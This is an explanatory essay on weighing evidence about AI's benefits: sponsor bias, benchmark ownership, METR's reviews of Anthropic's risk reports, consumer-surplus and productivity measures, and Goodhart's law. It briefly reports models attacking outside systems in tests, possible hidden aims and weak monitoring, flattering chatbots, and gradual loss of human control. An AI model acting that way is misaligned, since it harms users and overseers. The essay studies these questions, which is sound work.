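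Economic studies are a closer parallel to claims about AI's value, because the analyst has to choose assumptions about prices and future events. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every study paid for by a drug company concluded that the company's own statin was good value.

Industry funding can also go with smaller reported benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments and found larger benefits in the studies that industry had not funded. One plausible reason is that a company wants to find out whether a drug will fail before it pays for trials on people. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's private tests before a launch may be less biased than the ones it publishes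 for customers. In the animal studies, however, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored papers drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 others, a gap that could just about be due to chance.

### What is known about AI research

Nobody has yet done for AI what Cochrane did for medicine, which was to compare the conclusions of industry-funded studies with those of other studies. The available studies of AI research count funding, citations and personal ties, and only a few look at what the research concluded.

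The largest recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The funding data come from the papers' own acknowledgements. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, when the data end. For 2018 to 2022, company-funded papers were cited far more often.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
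| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

These figures show that industry-funded work gets more attention, but not that its findings are biased. A paper can collect thousands of citations because it introduces a useful tool, as Meta's paper on the programming library PyTorch did. Companies may also fund researchers who were already famous.

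Two of the study's headline numbers are weaker than they look. The study calculated the share of high-impact papers, 12% for industry-funded papers against 4% and 2% for the other groups, by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each. Because the citation threshold rises with the index, a large group will tend to get a lower percentage than a small one of equal quality. The medians are a fairer comparison. Funding type also accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% the study reports, because 0.133 is the correlation and has to be squared.

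The title's claim of "greater insularity" also needs care. Industry-funded papers cite one another more than other papers cite them, by about two percentage points, but the same tendency is even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, because the database did not include it.

Personal ties are harder to trace than grants. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The most thorough check of such ties covers social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and checked each author for recent funding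 from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, a job there, or a joint paper with an employee.

They found industry ties covered by the journals' rules in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. A third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Only 21% of individual authors had industry ties, but the share of papers is higher because a paper counts if any one of its authors has a tie.

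This is strong evidence of poor disclosure and weaker evidence of bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count having once written a paper with a Microsoft engineer as a tie, even for a study of Facebook. But they found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or experiments on sharing may need more help from a platform. The study did not test whether researchers with ties reached more favourable conclusions.

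When the team compared editors' CVs with public funding records, the records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. A declaration of "no competing interests" in a paper on AI is therefore a poor substitute for looking up the authors' CVs and earlier papers.

### Benchmarks have owners

Much of the evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Someone pays for each benchmark, writes its tasks and decides who may see them. A developer that has seen the tasks has an advantage over one that has not, because it could train on them or use them to decide which version of its model to release.

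In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best models then scored under 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge until that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about the support.

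OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the benchmark's core. It could see most of the solutions, though Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. Epoch conceded that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors.

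When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Models have since scored far higher than either result. In December, nobody outside the two organisations knew about the access, so nobody else could judge how much it mattered.

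A company can report results selectively without having seen the test questions. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that a model called Maverick ranked second. Meta noted in small print that it had tested an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

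*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study published the same month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody is dishonest. If 27 variants are equally good and luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the luckiest will score about 20 points above its true level. The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test in private, and they disputed some of the study's figures. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which sells competing models, so a company with a commercial interest also helped fund the criticism.

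### Safety funders and philanthropists

Donors with no AI product to sell still have priorities, and researchers who need grants learn what those are. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who concluded that those risks were small would weaken the case for her next grant. Money from a safety funder may favour findings of danger, just as money from a developer may favour findings of benefit. Nobody has measured either effect in AI, and it would be unfair to assume one and ignore the other.

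Some safety donors also have ties to the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Coefficient Giving, later led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Developers also fund safety research directly, and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment could make it a far larger funder than most of the charities whose researchers now criticise OpenAI.

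Having many funders offers some protection, because one public agency may fund work that another overlooks. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and nonprofit bodies funded 51% of the papers in their data, about five times industry's share. But across the wider set of papers they traced, the most frequent of those funders, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, accounted for only 3% of funding mentions. Research on catastrophic risk has relied on far fewer donors, so the preferences of two or three of them can shape a whole topic.

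### How far to discount a sponsored result

Ignoring all sponsored research would mean discarding much of what is known, but a reader who takes it at face value will believe too much. Probability can help the reader decide how much weight to give it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose an investigator thinks the tutoring chatbot is 50% likely to improve learning. She then reads an independent study with a positive result. Such a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the benefit is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Out of 200 such chatbots, 100 of which work, independent studies would have positive results for 80 that work and 20 that do not. Of the 100 with positive results, 80 work, so her estimate should rise to 80%.

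A sponsored study of a chatbot might have a 90% chance of a positive result if the chatbot works and a 60% chance if it does not. If 100 chatbots that work and 100 that do not were each studied this way, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would get positive results. About 60% of the chatbots with positive results would therefore work.

| Study and result | Chance if the benefit is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
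| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, positive | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Sponsored, positive | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, negative | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Sponsored, negative | 10% | 40% | 20% |

With these numbers, an unfavorable result from a sponsor's study is as strong as evidence as one from an independent study. For example, OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that ChatGPT's heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and OpenAI's funding is no reason to discount that finding.

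Honest studies can produce a false positive rate of 60% if the company chooses which ones to publish. Suppose it runs five studies, each as good as the independent one, and publishes only a positive one. If the chatbot does not work, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it does work, at least one positive result is almost certain. A reader who knows that the company ran five studies should end up about 60% confident that the chatbot works.

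Further positive sponsored studies would raise the investigator's belief slowly. A second would raise it from 60% to 69%, a third to 77% and a fourth to 84%, so it takes four to raise it more than a single independent study would. This assumes that the four studies' flaws are unrelated. If all of them test pupils straight after the session, they share a weakness and the later ones add much less.

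How much to discount a sponsored study is a judgement. In this example, sponsored studies are positive 1.5 times as often as independent ones. That is a stronger effect than Cochrane found in medicine, so an investigator who trusted the medical figures would discount less. She should also look at how the study was run. The figures for independent studies may be nearly right for a sponsored one if the researchers published their plan in advance, chose the comparison themselves, held the raw data and could publish without the company's permission. Those figures should not be used for a study that the company could have stopped from being published.

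### What only the developer knows

Companies' strong reply to all this is that they hold data and expertise nobody else has. OpenAI can see how more than a billion people use ChatGPT and can run A/B tests on them, while a university would struggle to recruit a thousandth of that number. Despite their warnings, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want companies and universities to separate completely, because researchers would lose access to data that exist nowhere else.

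The reply supports using companies' evidence, but not letting companies be the only ones to examine it. One compromise is for the developer to write up the evidence and an outsider to check it, including the parts the public cannot see. The best-documented attempt at this concerns safety claims, but claims that a product benefits people could go through the same process.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

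Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models. Since 2025 it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, rates that risk as low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had previously rated it "very low" and attributed the change to incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests. One part of the report argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding dangerous abilities or aims. It includes Claude's review of that argument, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

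METR published its review of that part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. But they thought the models were mostly safe because their abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Misalignment here means having aims that conflict with those of the people in charge.

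This matters more for the future than for July, because if the models are safe due to their limited ability, the reassurance will stop holding as they improve. A reader who had only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known that.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders now know that the public version is too flattering on this point, but because they cannot see the examples, they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about how serious the weakness is.

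METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find gaps in the argument, but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It removed nothing, and METR says the minor changes it made after hearing from Anthropic did not affect its conclusions. The veto still matters, because if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public would probably never have heard of it.

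METR had much better access for another part of the same report, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. The public version of the report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

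The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, and Anthropic publicly admitted being "less confident" in it. But the statement omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

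Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic, in an earlier report on the same subject, had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was small and its questions were badly framed. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. After METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both organisations revised what they had written.

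It is disputed whether METR is independent enough. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used computing credits they gave it. It also discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This objection affects how to read these reviews, apart from the further problem of how to secure an evaluator's position over the long run.

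METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work, so it has a reason to be agreeable. Its agreement that the risk is low therefore deserves some discount, like a positive result from a sponsored study. Its criticisms deserve less of one, because it could have lost access by making them. In both May and October, METR said Anthropic's evidence was not good enough.

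## Choosing what to count as benefit

An outside reviewer can confirm that a developer's figures are correct without learning whether its product does any good. If the tutoring company reports that subscriptions have doubled, an auditor can check the accounts but can't tell from them whether students are learning mathematics. Subscriptions are a proxy measure, a countable stand-in for a benefit that is harder to count. A good proxy needs high construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what people use it to measure.

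Evaluators of AI mostly choose among six measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | Whose interest it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue (price × units sold) and valuation (share price × number of shares) | What customers pay now, and what investors expect the company to earn | Gains to users beyond the price, and costs to other people | Investors, and developers with fast-growing sales |
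| Consumer surplus (the most users would pay − what they do pay) | Gains to users, including users of free products | Harm to non-users, and users' mistakes | Developers with many free users |
| Productivity (output ÷ hours worked) | How much more people produce at work | Whether the extra output is useful, and benefits outside paid work | Employers, and developers that sell to them |
| Performance on paid tasks (tasks done to a professional standard ÷ tasks tried) | What AI could do in a job | Whether anyone uses the work, and what happens to the people AI replaces | Developers that sell to businesses |
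| Users' wellbeing (average outcome with AI − average outcome without it) | Effects that users may not notice | People outside the study | Regulators and health charities |
| Distribution (gains and losses listed by group) | Who gains and who loses | How to weigh one group against another | Governments and donors concerned with inequality |

Economists tend to measure benefit by consumer surplus, finance ministries by productivity, and public health researchers by wellbeing. A measure that suits a funder can still be the right one, but an investigator should ask whether the developer would have chosen it if the result had been bad.

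### The case for trusting markets

The argument that users know what helps them applies to their spending as well as their ratings. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. A committee rating AI tools would not know that a plumber uses a chatbot to write quotes in a second language, or what that is worth to him, but his subscription reflects both without his having to explain them.

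Even critics of where AI may take the economy accept much of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coffee. People in richer countries can reliably buy it because farmers, logistics workers and baristas keep a complicated supply chain going, mostly by acting in their own interest.

Revenue is a poor measure of benefit even when a market works well. Suppose a million users each pay $20 for a chatbot that they value at $60. Revenue is $20 million and consumer surplus is $40 million. If the company raises the price to $50 and nobody leaves, revenue grows to $50 million and the surplus shrinks to $10 million, though the chatbot is no more useful than before. If the company gives the chatbot away, revenue is zero and the surplus is $60 million.

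The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Defenders of markets can therefore argue that revenue understates what AI does for people. Valuation has the further weakness of including investors' guesses about future profits. It can rise because investors expect a company to face less competition and charge more.

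### What users would need to give up AI

Most people use chatbots for free, so the price is a poor measure of what the product is worth to them. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person received one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

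A person's willingness to accept is the smallest sum they would take to give up a product. A yes or no to one offer doesn't reveal that sum, so the researchers estimated the average across users.

1. They fitted a curve to the share of users who refused at each amount. The share falls as the offer rises.
2. They took the area under the curve between $0 and $500 as the average willingness to accept, which came to $124.50 a month.
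3. They multiplied by 115.3 million adult users and by 12 months. $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 is about $172 billion a year.

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly after March. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue.

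The typical user values AI at much less than the average. Half of users would have given it up for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion rather than $172 billion. But 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the average, or nearly half. Some of them may depend on AI for their work and value it at far more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. However, the offers were hypothetical, and some respondents may have refused money they would accept if the offer were real.

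Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers gain far more from AI than AI companies earn. Their figure for worldwide revenue, $14.2 billion, came from the research firm Gartner's forecast for 2025. It is already out of date, since Anthropic alone now earns more than that in a quarter. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, though, and the comparison concerns consumers. The gap is probably still large, but estimating it requires newer figures.

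OpenAI, with its many free users, could use such an estimate to argue that it gives away much more than it earns. The researchers caution that the estimate isn't a full account of welfare, because it omits effects on other people, "digital addiction", and any loss or gain of expertise.

### Output at work

Productivity matters to governments because growth in output per hour is the main way that wages and tax revenue rise over time. Forecasts of AI's effect on it differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to add less than 0.66% over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* explains that he limits the possible gain by the share of the economy made up of tasks AI can do. To use invented numbers,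 if those tasks make up 5% of the economy and AI makes them 10% cheaper, the gain is 0.5%, however impressive users find the AI. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, has forecast gains of 1.5 percentage points a year.

Some economists now see AI's effect on productivity in official US figures. Imas changed his earlier view in March 2026, judging in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest data showed signs of it. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the work on consumer surplus, agrees. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, and that the growth could come from spending on data centres rather than from people using AI well.

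Even a perfectly accurate productivity figure would not measure welfare. Collis, another of the economists behind the surplus estimate, argues that productivity and welfare diverge when digital products are free. If a family replaces a $30 tutoring session with a free chatbot and the child learns just as much, the family is $30 better off, but measured economic output falls by $30.

Developers also test their models on work that people would normally pay for. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and professionals judge whether the AI's work is as good as a human expert's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines its main score as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge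 the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

Measured performance depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3% of the 240 freelance projects. The best model on those projects in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The top score had been 2.5% eight months earlier, and stronger models have come out since. The freelance projects are longer, averaging about 25 hours by the totals in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and many require video animation, architecture or game development.

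In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on these benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. A high score also doesn't show who benefits. When AI makes a $600 animation, the client saves money and a freelancer loses a commission, but the result counts as a success on the benchmark regardless of how the gain compares with the loss. Developers also decide which scores to publish. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include a score of 41.4% on the AutomationBench test but no score for GDPval.

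### Where markets mislead

**Costs to other people.** An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. Suppose the company behind the chatbot whose million users gain $40 million makes a profit of $10 million. If some of those users flood ten million other people with convincing spam, costing each person $6 in wasted time and fraud, the harm is $60 million. Society is $10 million worse off, but the company's revenue and its users' surplus are unchanged.

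Companies have little reason to report such harms. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that the filing treats harms such as job losses as possible costs to Anthropic. This is expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but nobody has to write an equivalent for everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a "Public Risk Statement" and has compiled, with Oxfam, a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who bore the harm. One entry concerns a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm. Anthropic's filing mentions overreliance once and never mentions loss of skills. The register is useful for deciding which harms to look for, though many of its cases involve other companies' systems.

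**Mistaken or dependent users.** If the million users each pay $20 for a chatbot that they believe is worth $60 to them but is really worth $5, a survey will find a surplus of $40 million when they have lost $15 million. Training a chatbot on users' approval makes such mistakes more likely. A high willingness to accept can also be a sign of dependence. A heavy smoker, for example, might demand a lot of money to stop for a month.

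Measuring wellbeing directly avoids relying on users' preferences, which can be mistaken. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, it revealed a small harm from flattery that users' preferences would have hidden. But wellbeing trials are slow and expensive, small effects are hard to detect, and a satisfaction score may miss a benefit such as catching a tax error.

**People unable to pay.** Suppose the tutoring company can build a feature for advanced pupils, whose parents will pay $60, or for pupils who have fallen behind, whose parents can afford $5. It will earn more from the advanced pupils even if those who are behind would learn four times as much. Measuring benefit by willingness to accept reduces this bias, because a poor user can ask for more than she could pay. In the American survey, income was only weakly related to how much users valued AI, but the survey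 covered only people who already used it.

An average or total can also hide one group's losses. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports a Stanford analysis that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while that of experienced workers held steady. The Stanford researchers attribute the fall to AI. Another study found that the market for these jobs began weakening early in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the fall must have another cause. Whatever the cause, a total for consumer surplus would not show that one age group had done badly.

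Because of these failures, anyone who treats sales as evidence of benefit first has to check who else the product harms, whether users can judge it, and who cannot afford it. The failures don't prove that a committee would choose better, since officials can also be wrong about what people need, and companies lobby them.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also pay for a product that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. For some students, the researchers would later draw an amount at random and carry out the deal if the student's answers implied that they would accept it.

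| Who deactivates | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all other participants at the university to do the same | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The bottom row suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had the platforms. The most common reason students gave for staying was the fear of missing out. A standard survey of consumer surplus would measure only the top row, so it would show that both platforms benefit their users.

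Bursztyn and colleagues express the difference as *S* = *M* − *N*, where *S* is the usual consumer surplus, *M* is the value to a user of the product's existence, and *N* is the wellbeing of someone who goes without it while others use it, compared with a world where nobody has it. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − *N*, so *N* is −79. Being left out of TikTok cost the average user the equivalent of $79 over four weeks, and avoiding that loss accounted for most of TikTok's apparent value.

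The researchers ran the same test on map apps, where being left out should matter much less, and found that people valued the apps' existence, so a general dislike of technology companies can't explain the result. Its size should be treated with caution, because the participants were students who had volunteered for a deactivation study. Also, only 46% of Instagram users would have paid anything for a joint exit, so Instagram's negative average reflects strong feelings among a minority. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers expect the effect to exist in other groups but differ in strength.

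The $172 billion estimate for AI has no comparable figure, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people only about giving up AI themselves. This probably doesn't matter for many uses. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses nothing when her neighbour does the same, so the chatbot resembles a map app. But it can matter when users compete. If pupils compete for a fixed number of university places, for example, each parent may pay for a tutoring chatbot because other parents have it. Every family would want money to give it up alone, yet they might all prefer that nobody used it, unless the extra learning was worth the cost.

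The value of the alternatives also depends on what other users do. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a proposed US ban of TikTok, in which people valued other social apps substantially more if all users were leaving TikTok than if they were leaving alone.

### If growth no longer depends on people

Markets respond to people who have money, and most people have money because they work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this link explains much of why economies serve human needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century.

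1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, and competition pushes companies to use it.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so households have less influence over what companies produce.
3. AI systems make more of the decisions about investment and purchasing.
4. Companies find it more profitable to supply AI operations, for example with computing infrastructure, than to supply households.

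Output and profits could keep growing throughout. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

An obvious objection is that if people own the AI, their wants will still direct spending, and governments could tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments or a basic income might keep people well off. They reply that redistribution on the necessary scale would be unprecedented, and that owners may be unable to supervise systems that decide too quickly for people to follow. The objection is strong against the claim that growth would serve nobody, but much weaker against the worry that it would serve only a few, since how widely the gains are shared depends on political choices that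 no one can predict.

The argument implies that revenue and productivity are useful measures of benefit only to the extent that they are connected to people's lives. Both count a dollar of output the same way whether it feeds a household or powers a data centre that serves only other machines. Measures of wellbeing and distribution would remain informative if that connection weakened, because they are based on observing people.

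### One tool, several verdicts

Researchers have measured the effects of AI coding tools from writing code to releasing the finished app, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on which stage they measure. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

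The team then looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not grown in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have not found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit.

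*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, which are code changes it has accepted. These rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues in the same months. They attributed an increase of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it.

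The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have faked the increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. But its reviewers could not keep up, and AI spending per change rose more than tenfold.

| Measure | Change with AI | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17 times as many | Demirer and colleagues |
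| Commits | Up 180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | Up 30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Early use of new apps | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |
| Pull requests per developer | Doubled | He and colleagues |
| Share of changes reversed | No increase | He and colleagues |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | Down from 89% to 68% | He and colleagues |

A company that sells coding tools could truthfully advertise the 180%, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that people use new apps no more than before. Neither figure shows whether the tools are worth their price. An employer needs to know how much the added features earn or save, but He and colleagues state that they did not measure the value of the extra code. For the public, releases and use are closer to a benefit than commits are.

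Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. People still have to review changes and prepare releases, so code that is written faster soon has to wait in a queue. Their estimates imply that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at these later stages. If so, software companies still need people, and the conditions that Kulveit and colleagues fear have not arrived in those companies. But the company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its queue largely by automating review. The share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, which suggests that the need for human effort can shrink quickly.

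In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised coding output by 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which describes the same research, less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

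### Making the choice

An evaluator should answer five questions before looking at any results, because each answer can change which product looks best. The answers here are for the tutoring chatbot.

1. **Whose benefit counts?** The pupils', although their parents pay. The evaluator should report results separately for pupils who have fallen behind, since a good average could hide a loss for them.
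2. **Compared with what?** With whatever pupils would otherwise do, which may be a textbook, a human tutor or nothing. The evaluator must also decide whether one pupil or the whole class goes without the chatbot. Where pupils compete for places, it is better to compare whole classes.
3. **Over what period?** A school year, with a test a month after the last session rather than straight after it.
4. **Which harms count?** Loss of the ability to work alone, time taken from sleep or friends, and extra work for teachers. If the evaluator leaves out a harm because it is hard to measure, such as human tutors' lost income, she should say so.
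5. **Which losses can no gain offset?** The company may not deceive pupils about their progress, even if deception raises their scores, and it may not release a version that it knows encourages self-harm.

If every harm is given a dollar value and weighed against gains, a gain of $60 for each of a million pupils could outweigh five ruined lives valued at $10 million each. But a rule against any risk of serious harm would forbid almost every product, including ones that prevent more harm than they cause. A workable limit therefore prohibits specific conduct by the company or sets a maximum level of risk, and allows smaller losses to be weighed against gains.

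These answers suggest judging the chatbot by a mathematics test that pupils sit without help and a check on their wellbeing. A school could still use consumer surplus to help decide whether the chatbot is worth its price, as long as parents see the test results before saying what they would pay.

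## Keeping a measure stable when people have reasons to change it

Suppose several schools agree to choose between tutoring chatbots by how well pupils do on a mathematics test taken without help. The companies' income now depends partly on the test, and it can stop being a good guide in three ways.

- **The definition changes.** The schools start letting pupils ask a chatbot for "hints" during the test. Scores rise, but they no longer measure what last year's scores measured.
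- **Behaviour adapts to the measure.** The test stays the same, and a company trains its chatbot to drill pupils in the dozen kinds of question that come up every year.
- **The measure replaces the value.** Teachers and parents come to think that being good at mathematics simply means scoring well. Nobody minds that pupils can't tell whether a loan is a bad deal, because the test has no question about loans.

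Comparing dated copies of the rules reveals a change of definition. Drilling for the test doesn't change the rules, so dated copies don't reveal it, but new questions do. People who have stopped caring about anything outside the test are harder to help, because they don't see that as a problem.

### When behaviour adapts

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people gain by scoring well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. Governments had noticed that the amount of money in an economy rose and fell with prices, and hoped to control prices by controlling money. Goodhart warned that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

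A measure can remain useful for a while after it becomes a target, so the popular claim that it immediately stops being a good measure is too strong. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, studied how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large "gold" model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then selected a language model's answers, or trained the language model, to score well with one of the smaller models. The gold model's scores also rose at first, but fell once the optimisation went far enough.

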